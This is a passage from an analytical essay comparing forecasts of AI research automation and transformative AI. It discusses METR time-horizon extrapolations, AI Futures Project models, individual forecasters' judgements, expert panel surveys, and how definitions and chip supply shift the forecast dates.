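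The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use recent data from Anthropic. If the acceleration there is temporary, or if METR overestimated AI's contribution to it, several of the forecast dates would change at once. The February date also relies on a small minority of the model's runs, and the team has no firm explanation of why the rest were wrong. When the team also required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May 2026, the date moved later.

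Karthik Tadepalli (2026) makes a more basic objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which doesn't show how quickly automated researchers would produce AI for every other kind of expert work. That step may need data from other fields, which AI companies can't collect just by thinking faster. He also suspects that more computing for experiments caused part of Anthropic's acceleration.

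The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland acknowledges that data could be a bottleneck and guesses that accounting for this would make his forecast slightly later. That delay seems too small if the missing data is a record of how thousands of different employers work. But such records may hardly matter if an automated researcher can invent an AI that learns as efficiently as a person.

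A lack of chips could also slow AI progress after research is automated. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but he changed his estimate of what follows by less. He argues that more research labour has already doubled the speed of progress, which rules out the strictest claims that computing limits research. He still considers later limits plausible and an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little less than even odds, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

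None of these dates includes the time needed to build chips for the whole economy. The AI Futures Project's definitions describe what AI can do but don't set a maximum price or a minimum number of copies. The team also forecasts how fast progress could be if technology were the only obstacle, and its main model doesn't include AI speeding up hardware research. Lifland and Halstead adjust their personal dates for that.

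### Extending METR's time horizons

Extrapolating METR's trend gives a date with less modelling. The table starts from 27 hours, the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, and extends the trend to tasks that would take a skilled person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, the recent rate | September 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
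| 6.5 months, the average since 2019 | April 2028 | March 2030 |
| 7.2 months, half the recent rate | June 2028 | August 2030 |

The 6.5-month figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last row shows what could happen if chip supply slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that halving the growth rate of computing would also halve the growth rate of time horizons. Better algorithms can't make up the difference in that model, because finding them also depends on computing. A forecaster who extends the 3.6-month trend to 2030 therefore assumes, whether or not they say so, that computing for AI research will keep growing as it has.

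The horizons themselves are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026 but felt by March that this was much too conservative. METR's newer, harder tasks gave an estimate of 27 hours in November, close to her original prediction, though results from the two sets of tasks may not be comparable.

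Such errors have little effect on forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. A consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the recent rate of growth that would shift dates by only about four months. The estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, the reanalysis did not test whether METR hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

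More importantly, the trend may not apply to ordinary jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who read the graph as a countdown to AI replacing knowledge workers, partly because the tasks it covers are unrealistic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to use. Progress may not have accelerated as much in work that is harder to check.

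METR's tasks also need little background knowledge. If the extra knowledge needed for real work makes every task harder by the same factor, models reach a given horizon on real work only 8 to 15 months later than on METR's tasks, as implied by METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers. The delay is much longer if longer tasks also require more experience of the workplace. For example, if a model's horizon on a firm's own work grows by only 1.4 times whenever it doubles on METR's tasks, the horizon on that work takes twice as long to double.

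The trend already includes some improvements in memory. Models have much longer context windows than in 2019, and agents keep notes during a task. Where these changes help on METR's tasks, they have raised the measured horizons. A forecaster who extends the trend and then predicts an earlier date because context windows are getting longer would count the same improvement twice.

But each attempt at a METR task starts from scratch, so the trend doesn't show whether models are gaining the ability to improve over, say, six months with one employer. If developers solved continual learning, it might affect jobs first, with little change in METR's results.

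### Forecasts from judgement

Ryan Greenblatt combines such trends with his own judgement. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, he calculated that horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer term. This was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce a jump to eight-hour tasks by then, and it hadn't. He took the smooth progress as evidence against sudden leaps.

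A comment under LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), apparently by Greenblatt, gives forecasts close to Lifland's, with a somewhat earlier date for the Automated Coder and a later one for TED-AI. This fits his view that ordinary training will gradually provide learning on the job, without a separate breakthrough. That view also gives him reason to expect slower progress where feedback is poor.

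Ege Erdil argued for much longer timelines in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2025. He said that models still lacked several abilities that remote workers need, including staying coherent over long projects, and that earlier gains of that size had taken enormous increases in computing. Computing can't keep growing at its recent pace much beyond 2030, so he expected the remaining gains to take longer. He also doubted that software research could speed itself up much without more chips for experiments. He forecast a date of 2045 or later, and by November 2026 he had moved it to 2040.

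Progress on long software tasks since then has weakened the first part of Erdil's argument. The part about chips depends on how soon AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion. If AI earns little until it can do whole jobs, investors may stop increasing their spending before it reaches that point, which would make his slower path more likely.

Surveys average many such arguments without showing which ones mattered. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panelists expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had predicted the previous summer. But the median date, assuming AGI comes this century, was still 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The question limits the price of AI labour but doesn't specify how AI will learn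 a job or whether chips will be scarce, so each panelist has to guess. One panelist could answer 2050 because they expect continual learning to be very hard, and another could give the same answer because they expect it soon, followed by a long shortage of chips.

Forecasters like these have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a good reason to treat the panel's dates as too late on average, but 18 months of mostly measurable progress is weaker evidence of how long it will take to automate the least measurable jobs.

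Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and in August the team put it at 70 to 90%. By that measure, the scenario was too early, though by much less than the panel's forecasts may be too late.

### The assumptions side by side

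| Forecast | Event and date | Where the date comes from | Learning on the job | Cost of serving | Chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI is affordable to train: 2050, later 2040 | Computing needed for training, estimated from biology | Happens in training; slow feedback makes it expensive | Small beside training | Price and budget trends continue |
| Davidson, 2023 | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks: about 3 years | Economic model with feedback from automation | No separate step | Included | Grows with investment |
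| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Transformative AI: a probability for each year | Effective computing compared with a threshold | No separate step | Left out | Spending and price trends |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Automation of all tasks: depends on settings | Planner divides chips between training and inference | No separate step; ignores data | Included for each task | Included; fast expansion costs more |
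| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence: 2027 as the most likely year | Scenario based on trends | Solved by daily updates to a shared model | Counted for AI researchers | 2.25-fold growth a year |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027; TED-AI: 35 to 65% before 2028 | Recent speedup of AI research | Automated research supplies it if needed | No price limit | No AI-driven hardware research in the main model |
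| METR's trend, extended | One-year software tasks: autumn 2028 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Only within a task | Left out | Past growth continues |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Automated Coder: around 2030; TED-AI later | Trends and judgement | Improves gradually with training | No price limit | Affects the pace of research |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation: 2040 | Judgement about missing abilities and chips | One of several weaknesses on long projects | Matters for wide use | Slows after about 2030 |
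| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AGI: 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Median of individual judgements | Left to each panelist | At most five times human cost | Left to each panelist |

Few of these forecasts account for the possibility that running AI will cost more if each user needs a separately trained model. Most either assume that one shared model will learn enough for everyone or predict only when AI will be able to do the work. This omission matters little for forecasts about AI research, because a lab's agents can share one model, but it makes forecasts about automating all office work less complete.

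### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The choice of milestone can move one forecaster's date by several years. In April 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2030 for the Automated Coder and about mid-2033 for TED-AI. He and Kokotajlo differed by two years on the Automated Coder. Requiring enough copies to do most office work could add between zero and several years, depending mainly on how much computing a day's work takes and whether users can share weights.

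Definitions explain much less of the gap between Lifland's forecast and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel forecast 2050 within weeks of Lifland forecasting 2033, even though its definition is easier to meet, because the AI doesn't have to match top experts. The panel's price limit could delay the date, but probably not by much. If the first capable AI cost 100 times too much and its price fell fivefold a year, it would get below the limit in less than three years. The panel also requires the AI to be on sale, and its forecasts allow for regulation and other delays that the AI Futures Project leaves out. Unless the panelists expect such delays to last more than a decade, most of the difference of about 17 years comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

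Greenblatt's position shows where that disagreement may lie. He expects automated coding slightly earlier than Lifland does, but AI that matches experts at everything slightly later. A forecaster could accept the fastest date for automated AI research and still expect automating office jobs to take until the 2040s, if AI can't learn what people learn in those jobs from research, code or any data that AI companies already have.
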